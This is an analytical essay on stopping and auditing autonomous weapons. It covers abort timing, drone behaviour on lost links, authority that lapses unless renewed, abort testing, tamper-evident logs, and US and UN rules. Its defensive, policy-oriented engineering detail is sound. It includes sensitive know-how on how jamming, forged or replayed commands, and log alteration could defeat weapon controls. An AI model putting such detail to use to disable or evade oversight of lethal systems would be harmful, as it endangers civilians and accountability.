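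Finally, the authoriser must not pass the decision on to software. The software should not be able to enlarge the area, extend the time limit, add a type of target or accept a weaker match than the officer approved. On this point the Schiff bill is stricter than the UN draft of December 2025, which would stop a weapon only from changing its mission "significantly" by itself.

When the targets are people, limits set in advance are not enough, because software working from a profile still determines which person dies. In September 2026 Türkiye told the UN group that it read the text as allowing autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised beforehand. That reading is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it would also permit the drone that killed the wounded man.

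## What does it take to stop an attack once it is authorised?

Abortability is the ability of a responsible person, or of a mechanism built into the weapon, to stop an authorised attack before it takes effect. For example, a sergeant who sees a drone diving towards an unconscious soldier can spare him only if the drone still responds to commands. Circumstances can change after an officer approves an attack, but the legal duty to cancel an attack on a protected target does not require every weapon to be recallable, and a shell cannot be recalled once it is fired.

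To stop an authorised attack, someone must notice that the situation has changed, decide to stop the attack and send a command. The weapon must then receive the command and obey it while stopping can still help. If any step fails, the attack goes ahead. An operator whose video has frozen will not know when to press the stop button, and a drone ten metres above the ground has no room to pull up.

### How much time is left?

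The time available is easy to estimate:

*Usable abort time = time to impact − noticing time − deciding time − transmission time − response time*

The time available to stop an attack is measured from when the situation changes. It must cover the weapon's response time, which is how long the weapon takes to turn away or disarm itself. If the time available is shorter than the time needed, the operator cannot stop the attack.

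Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it, begins its dive from a kilometre away at 50 metres per second. At that moment a child steps into the street. The table uses assumed figures to compare this case with a missile fired from seven kilometres away at 700 metres per second, and with a swarm in which five drones dive at five different people at once.

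| Seconds | Loitering munition with live video | Fast missile | Swarm: stopping the fifth drone individually | Swarm: one command to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to impact | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Noticing | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding | 3 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Transmission | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Usable abort time | 10 | −1 | −2 | 7 |

The operator of the loitering munition has ten seconds to spare, but the delays also add up to ten seconds, so he cannot respond in time to a child who appears in the last ten seconds of the dive. A child running at five metres per second covers 50 metres in that time, so before the dive starts, the operator should look for people up to 50 metres outside the area the explosion would reach.

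The crew has too little time to stop the missile, mainly because they fired it from close range. A cruise missile that flies 480 kilometres at 240 metres per second is in the air for more than half an hour. Its controllers could stop it in that time if it had a receiver, as the American Tomahawk has had since 2004.

With the swarm, the operator needs three seconds to judge each attack, so he can stop four drones before time runs out on the fifth. A single command to the whole swarm spares him from judging the attacks one by one, even if the drones need five seconds to relay it. But it also cancels every justified attack, so he may hesitate to give it.

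If the operator has approved only a target profile, he may not know whom a drone has picked until it dives. An army can give him time to veto the attack by making the drone mark its target on his screen and circle for 15 seconds first. But if he is looking elsewhere, the drone still dives on a person nobody specifically approved.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score human control of cyber weapons in a similar way. They rate each weapon from 0 to 1 on five criteria, including the ability to override it and the time between an action becoming visible to its operators and becoming irreversible. They then average the ratings, with weights they describe as illustrative.

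An average is a poor way to judge a process in which every step must work. Under Nayak and colleagues' formula, a weapon that gave its operators no time but had full marks on everything else would score 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.875 in one of their main examples. They recognise that high marks can hide a low one, and require a separate check on each.

### Ways to stop a weapon

In a wave-off, the weapon breaks off its dive and climbs away. The maker of the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, advertises this feature. The operator can attack again later, so he loses little by waving the weapon off when he is unsure. A wave-off works only if the weapon has enough power and height to climb, and the software must not select another target during the climb.

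A glide bomb has no engine, so its crew can only divert it to a safe point, ideally one they chose before release. Someone has to check that this point is still empty. The order to divert also has to come early. A bomb that can accelerate sideways at 30 metres per second squared will land about 375 metres from its original aim point if the order arrives five seconds before impact, but only 60 metres away if it arrives two seconds before.

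Self-destruction blows up the weapon in mid-air. This keeps it out of enemy hands, but fragments may hit people below. It can also take longer than the designers expect. When SpaceX's Starship rocket went out of control in April 2023, it took about 40 seconds to break up after its destruct charges fired. A drone should be much easier to destroy, but engineers still need to measure the delay on the actual weapon.

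A weapon can also disarm its own warhead. A 1996 landmine protocol, part of the convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons, distinguishes two ways to do this. In self-deactivation, the weapon irreversibly uses up a component it needs, such as a battery. In self-neutralisation, a built-in mechanism makes it inoperable. A drone disarmed either way can still hit someone at 50 metres per second, and it leaves explosive on the ground where a child or an enemy could find it.

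Other mechanisms act without an operator. A timer can end the weapon's authority to attack after, say, two hours, but this does not help a soldier who surrenders after one hour. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was programmed to stop spreading after a date in June 2012, but researchers had found it on computers in many countries two years earlier.

A geographic limit stops a weapon from attacking outside a set area. Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, can destroy itself if it finds no target in the area its crew has chosen. The limit is only as accurate as the weapon's navigation. If jamming blocks satellite signals and a drone's estimate of its position drifts by one metre per second, the estimate may be 600 metres out after ten minutes. To keep the drone from attacking outside the intended area, the commander would have to draw the boundary 600 metres inside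 that area's edge.

### What should a weapon do when it loses its link?

Jamming, hills or a broken aerial can cut a drone off from its operator, as often happens in Ukraine, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do if it loses contact.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The attack may still succeed | Nobody can stop it |
| Return | The army keeps the drone | It brings a live warhead home, and the enemy may follow it |
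| Wait | The link may recover | The drone runs out of power, and the approval grows old |
| Disarm | The drone attacks nobody | The enemy can defeat it simply by jamming |

If a drone is jammed a few seconds before it hits a target that an operator has approved, continuing adds little risk, because it would usually be too late to stop the attack anyway. A drone that is still looking for a person to attack when it is jammed should not continue, because the operator would have approved only a target profile, not the specific person.

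Returning to base after losing contact can go wrong. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter on a test flight in Maryland, lost contact with its operators. It was supposed to go back and land by itself, but it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before they regained control. An enemy may also exploit the return flight. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer made the still unproven claim that his side had jammed its link and then fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base.

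Waiting works best if the operator must approve the attack again when the link returns, because a target approved ten minutes ago may have left and someone else may be standing there. Designers can also combine these behaviours. A drone might circle for a minute, fly to an empty area if it still has no link, and disarm itself there.

#### Why silence should mean stop

After a stop command is sent, the drone carries on unless the message arrives, and the jamming that makes an operator want to stop it may also block the message. Nayak and colleagues give an abort that is always available twice the marks of one that needs a channel that may be unavailable.

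The alternative is authority that lapses unless someone renews it. If the link fails, the drone receives no more renewals and may not attack once its last one expires. The US Strategic Air Command used this principle for nuclear bombers in the late 1950s. Bombers that took off on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. The principle is older in the law of naval war, where a Hague convention of 1907 prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

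The hard part is choosing how long each renewal lasts. Suppose the operator's station sends a renewal every ten seconds and each has a 70% chance of arriving. If a renewal lasts 30 seconds, authority lapses when three in a row fail to arrive, and the chance that any given three all fail is 2.7%. If it lasts 60 seconds, six in a row must fail, and the chance falls below 0.1%. The longer period wastes fewer drones but leaves each one beyond the operator's control for longer when contact is lost. Real jamming is less random, since a strong jammer blocks every message while the drone is in range.

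A drone allowed thirty seconds after losing its link could still finish an attack on an approved target, since it needs only about eleven seconds to cross the range of a portable jammer. An army would keep most of the benefit of terminal guidance and give up only the drone's ability to keep searching for targets.

A drone with 30 seconds of authority can complete a 20-second dive towards a child before that authority lapses. A weapon that may kill people therefore needs a stop command, which can prevent a mistake in the final seconds, as well as authority that lapses, which prevents a long unsupervised search. A person should renew the authority, because an automatic renewal from the station would show only that the radio works and would continue even if the operator fell asleep. Requiring the operator to press a key every ten seconds only partly solves this, because he may soon do it without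 looking.

### What the rules and bills require

The Pentagon requires a weapon to stop or request instructions if it cannot keep to its intended time and area. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the limit on area was added in 2023. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the standard of proof is now softer. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements, and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

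The U.S. Department of Defense's directive also requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not define "unacceptable", so an army could argue that a weapon met this test even if it killed one wrong person before its operator stopped it.

The 2023 changes also made some defensive weapons harder to stop by hand. Scharre explains that under the 2012 exemption, people beside the weapon could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. If no personnel are near an exempt weapon now, its operator may be unable to stop it without a working communications link.

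The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive dropped that rule. The practical difference may be small, because senior officials could approve exceptions under the old directive and their approval is generally still needed under the new one. A drone designed to select and engage targets by itself after losing its link has an autonomous mode, which generally triggers that requirement. But the old rule was a clearer instruction to engineers about what such a drone must not do.

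Senator Schiff's bill would restore the rule and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, though with the possible loophole for "general classes" of targets. The clause also does not address targets approved before the link failed. A drone could attack one of them an hour later if its time limit had not expired.

The U.S. Senate bill has stricter rules for ending an attack than the directive. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits would have to end the attack, and preparations could not restart until its operator and commander had carried out a further evaluation, identified what was deficient and recommended changes. That could take days, so a drone already in the air would need a safe way to end its flight, which the bill does not specify. The bill would also require real-time or near-real-time feedback on the weapon's status and the quality of its data, which should help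 operators notice problems sooner.

The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025 recommends that states make sure an autonomous weapon can be switched off in time "and/or" has a built-in way to destroy or disarm itself. The "and/or" weakens the recommendation considerably. A drone with a two-hour self-destruct timer and no receiver would comply, although nobody could stop it during those two hours. So would a drone that an operator can switch off by radio but that keeps attacking when the radio fails. A better text would require both measures for any weapon that might kill people.

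Some states may resist making a drone's authority to attack lapse when it loses its link. According to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Authority that lapses is compatible with this view, because the drone could still navigate and defend itself and would lose only its permission to attack.

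### The costs of a stop function

An enemy who can imitate the abort command can protect himself from every weapon that obeys it. Encryption makes this difficult, but the weapon must also reject a genuine command that the enemy has recorded and sent again, for instance by checking a number that changes with each message. Each weapon should have its own key, so that capturing one does not let the enemy stop the rest. These checks take time, and they may occasionally fail and block a genuine command.

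If authority lapses unless it is renewed, the enemy has an easier way to stop an attack, because he only needs to jam the renewals. An army that uses this system accepts that it will waste some drones. A false stop command usually wastes a weapon and an opportunity, whereas a false renewal could kill an innocent person, so armies have more reason to guard against forged renewals. But wrongly stopping an attack can also lead to deaths if the drone was about to hit a gun that was shelling a town.

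A weapon that comes back can kill the people who launched it. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank her, killing 78 of her crew. That torpedo was faulty and was not meant to return, but an armed drone flying home with a damaged fuse poses a similar danger. The fuse should disarm before the drone crosses friendly lines, and the drone should land well away from people.

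Disarming a defensive weapon when it loses contact with its supervisor may be more dangerous than letting it continue. Suppose a base under attack faces an average of one missile an hour, each of which would kill ten people, and its automatic gun would stop them all. If the gun disarms for six minutes after losing contact, one person would die on average. Letting it continue is better if its mistakes would do less harm than that, which is plausible for a gun that fires only at missiles in closed airspace. Its authority to fire should still expire when the airspace reopens. A gun that fires at people should disarm, because no supervisor would be able to recognise a refugee or a surrender.

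It also helps to put the supervisor beside the gun. A sailor who can cut its power doesn't need a radio.

### Can tests show that an abort works?

A useful test covers everything from the first sign of trouble to the weapon's response. Testers could fly a drone with an inert warhead towards a target and, without warning the operator, move a child-sized dummy into its path. They would record how long each step took and whether the drone missed by a safe distance. They should repeat this under jamming, with a low battery, with several drones attacking at once, and with forged commands. The slowest results matter more than the average. If the typical operator stops the drone in ten seconds but one in twenty takes 25 seconds, those slower operators will be too late to stop a 20-second dive.

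Showing that an abort is highly reliable takes many tests. If every test succeeds, engineers need 59 to be 95% confident that the abort works at least 95% of the time. They need 299 for a reliability of 99%, and almost 3,000 for 99.9%. This assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Few armies will fly thousands of drones to test an abort, so engineers would have to combine flights with component tests and simulations.

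Diplomats have argued about the role of simulation in testing. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the September talks, the chair explained that successive drafts had steered testing towards simulations to stop battlefields from becoming test grounds. He acknowledged that it was still unclear what counted as a realistic simulation. Russia proposed the wording "simulations in the operational environment", which does not resolve this. Simulations can test thousands of rare combinations of events, but they cannot prove that a real receiver will pick up a command through enemy jamming. Trials on a military test range can prove this without putting civilians at risk.

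Neither the directive nor the Schiff bill sets a success rate or a maximum delay for aborts. Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that there are clear procedures for deactivating or terminating functions, which is much easier than showing that the procedures work in time. Both texts require retesting after a weapon is changed, to check that critical safety features still work. The Schiff bill also requires tests with realistic civilian activity, quarterly cyber tests and a central record of weapon failures. Testers could use all of these to examine aborts, but the bill does not require this.

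Some of the most useful public evidence comes from landmines designed to destroy themselves. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon expected about one such mine in 10,000 to fail to self-destruct. American forces had used about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, so about 12 should have failed. A contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait found nearly 2,000 that had, more than a hundred times the expected number. Many may never have armed properly, and their batteries would have run down anyway, so they may not still have been able to explode when stepped on.

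Autonomous drones use different mechanisms, so that figure does not predict how often their aborts will fail. But it is a good reason not to accept a manufacturer's demonstration done in clear weather, with a strong signal and an operator who knows the order to stop is coming.

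## What must be recorded so that an authorisation can be checked?

Auditability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards who authorised what, on which information, and what the weapon did. It depends heavily on what the army saved at the time. Mines that failed to destroy themselves in Kuwait were still in the ground for a contractor to find, but a drone that attacks the wrong person destroys itself and may kill the only witness.

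An inquiry into an attack has to establish who authorised it and under what authority, what that person saw, what the weapon sensed, which software and settings it was running, why the target matched, and whether anyone tried to stop it. Memory is unreliable for most of this. Because the *Vincennes* had recorded the aircraft's altitude, investigators could correct the crew's account that it was descending. They still needed interviews to learn why the crew had been wrong, which the recording could not show.

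### A sample record

Suppose a captain approves an attack on a man who seems to be setting up a machine gun beside a farm, and a drone kills him. His family says he was a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe. The army's record, which is invented, looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | Captain, logged in with her card and code at 14:05 | Who approved the attack? | Was somebody else using her login? |
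| Authority | Brigade order 31, valid until 18:00 | Under what authority? | Was the order lawful? |
| Limits | One person (track 7), within 200 metres of a set point, until 14:40 | What did she approve? | Did she understand the limits? |
| Display | 22 seconds of video, labelled "machine gunner, 0.91" | What was on her screen? | What did she look at? |
| Approval | Opened 14:31:02, approved 14:31:13 | How long did she take? | Did she judge the evidence? |
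| Software | Recognition model 4.2, minimum score 0.85 | Which model and settings? | Had lawyers reviewed this version? |
| Sensor data | One image a second until the dive at 14:31:50, then none | What did the drone sense before the dive? | What did it sense during the dive? |
| Match | 0.91 at approval, track lost for three seconds, 0.88 when regained | How closely did the figure match? | Why did it match, and was it the same man? |
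| Stop command | Sent 14:32:05, no acknowledgement | Did anyone try to stop the attack? | Did the drone receive the command? |
| Impact | Last signal 14:32:10, by the drone's clock | When did the attack end? | Who died? |

A reviewer can learn more by comparing the fields than by reading each one separately. The captain had 22 seconds of video available but approved the attack after 11, so she cannot have watched it all at normal speed. The software also lost track of the man for three seconds before it picked up a figure again. Unless somebody checked that the figure was the same man, the captain may have approved an attack on one person while the drone killed another.

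The record cannot show whether the dead man was a farmer. To find out, somebody has to visit the farm, speak to the family and look at what was lying beside the body. An army that never investigates who died will discover few of its mistakes, even if its logs are perfect. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

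If the captain had approved only a target profile, the record could be just as complete, but the display field would be empty because she would not have seen anyone. Good records make an attack easier to investigate, but they do not make up for the lack of a human decision about the target.

### Why did the target match?

The log records that the software scored the man at 0.91. It does not include a reason for the score, because a neural network computes it through millions of small calculations, few of which mean anything to a person reading them.

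An investigator can begin by running the saved image through a saved copy of model 4.2. If the score is again 0.91, the log is probably accurate, but the investigator still does not know what in the image produced the score. Some tools draw a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the result, but these maps can mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some popular methods drew much the same map even after what the network had learned was replaced with random numbers.

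Experiments on the model are usually more informative. The investigator might erase the pipe from the image and find that the score falls to 0.40. She might then run the model on 1,000 pictures of farmers carrying pipes and find that it labels 120 of them as machine gunners. She still can't fully explain the network, but she knows that it confuses pipes with guns and that testers could have discovered this before the attack.

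The American bills require records of a weapon's "decision logic", but what that means depends on the weapon. For the Harpy, which compares radar signals with a stored library, the logic is the library entry that matched. For a neural network, it could mean the minimum score of 0.85, which is easy to record, or the reason the network produced a score of 0.91, which perhaps nobody can give. A useful rule would require everything an investigator needs to repeat the calculation and test variations of it.

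### Did the approval control the attack?

The captain's approval at 14:31:13 does not prove that the drone needed it to attack. The drone might have attacked anyway, or the captain might have approved an attack on a different figure.

A digital signature can link the two. The captain's card holds a secret key and uses it to produce a code that the drone can check but an outsider cannot forge. The code covers the target, the limits and the software version, and the drone cannot arm its warhead without it. Investigators can test copies of the drone with no code, an expired code and a code for another target.

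*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version for AI systems in general. A "legal interlock" would check each act against signed orders before the system carried it out, and could refuse the act or refer it to a named officer. Each check would record its result, the version of the orders and a fingerprint of the data. Some kinds of attack would need clearance from each of several officers' interlocks. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

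Records of refusals also help investigators check whether drones attack only with approval. If officers refused 50 attacks and the drones carried out none of them, investigators could be about 95% confident that drones carry out fewer than 6% of refused attacks. A log that contains only approvals cannot provide this evidence, because the approved attacks would look the same even if the approval button did nothing.

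Even a signature that controls the weapon proves only that somebody used the captain's card and code, not that she thought about the decision.

### Getting the record out before impact

An airliner's flight recorder survives most crashes because it is heavily armoured. A small attack drone cannot carry that much armour, and its warhead would be centimetres from the recorder, so it has to send its record before it explodes. Blycha and colleagues' worked example does not face this problem because its fictional search-and-rescue drone returns its records when contact resumes.

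The army can store the approval, the orders and what the display showed at the operator's station, so losing the drone does not justify losing these records. The drone needs to send only what it sensed and did. If its link carries 10,000 bits a second, a 20-second video at two million bits a second would take more than an hour to send, but a 20-kilobyte still image would take 16 seconds and a 500-byte summary less than half a second. The drone could therefore send the summary and one image during a 20-second dive.

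It would be safer to send the image and the summary at the start, before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer. An army could prevent the drone from diving until the station confirms that it has received both. This would waste some drones whose links fail early, but nobody could call off an attack by those drones.

#### Clocks that disagree

In the sample record, the operator sent the stop command five seconds before impact. If transmission and response take two seconds each, the drone had just enough time to turn away. But the command time came from the station's clock and the impact time from the drone's. If the station's clock was two seconds slow, the operator sent the command only three seconds before impact, which was too late.

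Small clock errors occur in real weapons. In February 1991 the clock in a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, was wrong by about a third of a second after running for 100 hours. The battery therefore looked for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

The station and the drone can compare clocks before launch and record the difference. They can also number their messages. If each signal the drone sends includes the number of the last command it received, the final signal shows whether the stop command arrived, even if their clocks differ.

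#### Secrets and suppliers

A full record may reveal how an army finds its targets, what its sensors can detect and how to fool its software. The army therefore has good reason to restrict access to the record, but doing so can also hide mistakes.

The supplier may hold the rest of the evidence. An investigator needs a copy of model 4.2 to rerun it, and may need the training images to learn why it confuses pipes with guns. The supplier might have deleted the old version, or might claim the images as a trade secret. The Senate's defence bill would help a little. According to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. A better protection is a contract that requires the supplier to deposit a copy of every version it delivers, with its test results.

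#### Alteration

The unit under investigation usually keeps the records. In 2005, for example, the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of its own interrogations, and prosecutors later decided not to bring charges for destroying them.

A tamper-evident log makes changes easier to detect. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters even a single pixel of an image. If an officer changes the approval time in an entry from 14:31:13 to 14:31:30, that entry's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. To hide the change, the officer has to recalculate every later entry.

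Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it without being detected, so somebody else must hold a recent hash. An inspector outside the unit could receive one every minute. A hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals almost nothing about the file, so the inspector could hold it without seeing any secrets. The number of entries might still reveal how many attacks the unit was making, but sending hashes at fixed intervals would hide this.

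These methods cannot detect a false entry made at the time or an event that nobody logged. They can prove that a tape is missing, but establishing what was on it requires the independent custodian to hold a full copy. The army could encrypt that copy so that opening it requires both the army's key and the inspector's.

### What the rules would require

The Schiff bill would require records of target selection data, decision logic and the actions of operators and the accountable commander, in enough detail for a review after the attack. Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials would have to verify that it has secure logging. Staff with the right clearance would have to be able to audit its technology and data, and the weapon would have to be protected against tampering.

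Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has an almost identical list, but weapons need to meet it only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a supplier could argue that logging was impracticable on a cheap drone. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the Senate committee's June version requires records of target selection data and logic. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House. The record-keeping duty will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that becomes law.

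Neither the Schiff bill nor the Kelly bill specifies how long the Pentagon must keep the records of an attack, or requires it to give a copy to anyone outside the unit. The Schiff bill also exempts software whose only purpose is to identify potential targets from its records duty. That exemption might cover a system like Lavender, even though investigators would want to know where a name came from. Another exemption covers defences against incoming missiles and shells when there is no time to approve each shot and nobody is likely to be hurt. It also lists "unmanned aircraft systems", which could mean defences against drones or the drones themselves.

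Kelly's bill is stronger on near misses. It would create a central database of incidents, including cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it. These cases are valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills someone. The bill would have the Pentagon copy aviation's safety reporting systems and let operators report concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal. The Schiff bill also protects people who report problems, but its confidentiality does not cover "significant misconduct", so an operator who had taken part in an unlawful attack might stay silent.

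Australia's defence department already requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each function that uses AI. According to Blycha and colleagues, staff must document every transfer of that accountability and be able to trace a system's outputs to its inputs.

The UN text is much less specific. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Press accounts of the cuts on the final day mention predictability and reliability, but not traceability or explainability. The December 2025 draft also covered the investigation of incidents. But as Britain pointed out, tracing an output does not necessarily identify an accountable person, so a treaty would also have to require a record of the human decision.

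### Legal review before fielding and after updates

An engagement record shows which software the weapon ran. Investigators also need to know whether anyone had found that software lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but it does not require them to publish the result.

Updating a model can invalidate an earlier legal review. If lawyers reviewed model 4.1 and the drone ran 4.2, its behaviour may have changed in ways that nobody examined. Blycha and colleagues argue that the duty to review should then apply again. They would register the exact state of the approved model, recheck it regularly, and treat unauthorised learning in the field as a reason to withdraw the system's authority to act.

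A hash can show that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters, because a harmless correction and a new type of target both produce a new hash. The hash must cover the settings too, because lowering the minimum score from 0.85 to 0.70 makes the drone attack more people without changing the model.

American proposals leave officials to judge which changes are large enough to require a new review or new tests. The Schiff bill requires a new review when changes "materially differ" from what officials approved. The Kelly bill requires testers to repeat their tests after a "significant" software update, but only for weapons that can attack without human supervision.

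Many small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them triggering such a rule. Suppose the approved model mistakes 2% of people carrying tools for gunmen, and each of ten updates adds half a percentage point. The error rate is then 7%, although no single update looked significant. Testers should compare each update with the last version that lawyers reviewed, using the same large set of images, and send the model back to the lawyers when the total change passes a fixed limit.

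Updates may soon become more frequent. Basumallik and colleagues report that President Trump's June order also told the Pentagon to revise its buying procedures to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Meanwhile, Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would test autonomous weapons under the Senate committee's version.

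### Who may inspect the records?

| Inspector | What they could check without classified access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether every weapon that has left the stores has a record and a named authoriser | May be responsible for the mistake |
| Inspector general | The same, and whether training and reviews took place on time | The defence secretary can block some inquiries |
| Legislature | Whether required reports and waiver notices arrived | Usually receives summaries, not records of single attacks |
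| Court | Wreckage, medical records, witnesses and published rules | The government may withhold secret evidence |
| Investor | Contract terms, and whether a demonstration model refuses to attack without approval | Cannot see how the customer uses the weapon |
| Supplier | Which versions it delivered, and whether their logging works | Has a financial interest, and often cannot see the customer's data |

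The first two usually have classified access, although they too may be unable to inspect an ally's software. The Pentagon's inspector general is the most promising of the six because it has access to secrets and its staff are outside the unit's chain of command. But its independence is limited. The defence secretary may stop an inquiry to protect national security, though Congress must then be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

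Congress would learn more under the Schiff bill than under Kelly's. Kelly's bill provides for twice-yearly classified briefings on trends in the incident store. The Schiff bill requires reports twice a year on significant operations, with a detailed account of any incident that killed or injured civilians. It would also require the defence secretary to attest in writing whether each weapon already in use complied, and to stop using any that did not.

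Existing law is weaker. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A targeting model used only by a small cell might not be covered.

An investor or supplier can verify a product's capabilities, but not how the army used it. They could ask the inspector general for a short public certificate giving the number of attacks examined, the number without a valid approval and the software versions in use. They would have to trust the inspector, but they could write a specific requirement for the certificate into a contract.

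### What counts as failing an audit?

An audit can fail a lawful attack, or miss a terrible mistake because the record looks lawful. The auditor's first task is to count the drones and the attack records. If a unit received 200 drones, has 150 left and can produce records for only 47 attacks, it has to explain the other three. If they crashed in training, the unit should be able to show that.

An attack should fail the check if it has no named authoriser, if the approval came after the drone had begun its dive, or if the weapon went outside the approved limits. It should also fail if the software was not a version cleared for use, or if the log's hashes do not match the inspector's copies. A very quick approval is a reason to question the officer, but it does not prove that the decision was wrong.

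The captain's attack would fail on at least one count, because the drone lost the man and then selected a figure again, and the record contains no sign that a human confirmed who it was. The attack would fail on a second count if lawyers had reviewed only model 4.1 and the changes in 4.2 were large enough to need a new review. The missing images from the dive would not be a failure if the link was too weak to carry them and the drone had sent its last image beforehand.

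A court cannot convict the captain just because a record is missing, since a prosecutor still has to prove what she knew and did. Even without a conviction, the army can withdraw the weapon from the unit until somebody explains why the record is missing. If a unit faced no consequences for losing a record, its officers would have little reason to preserve one that might incriminate them.
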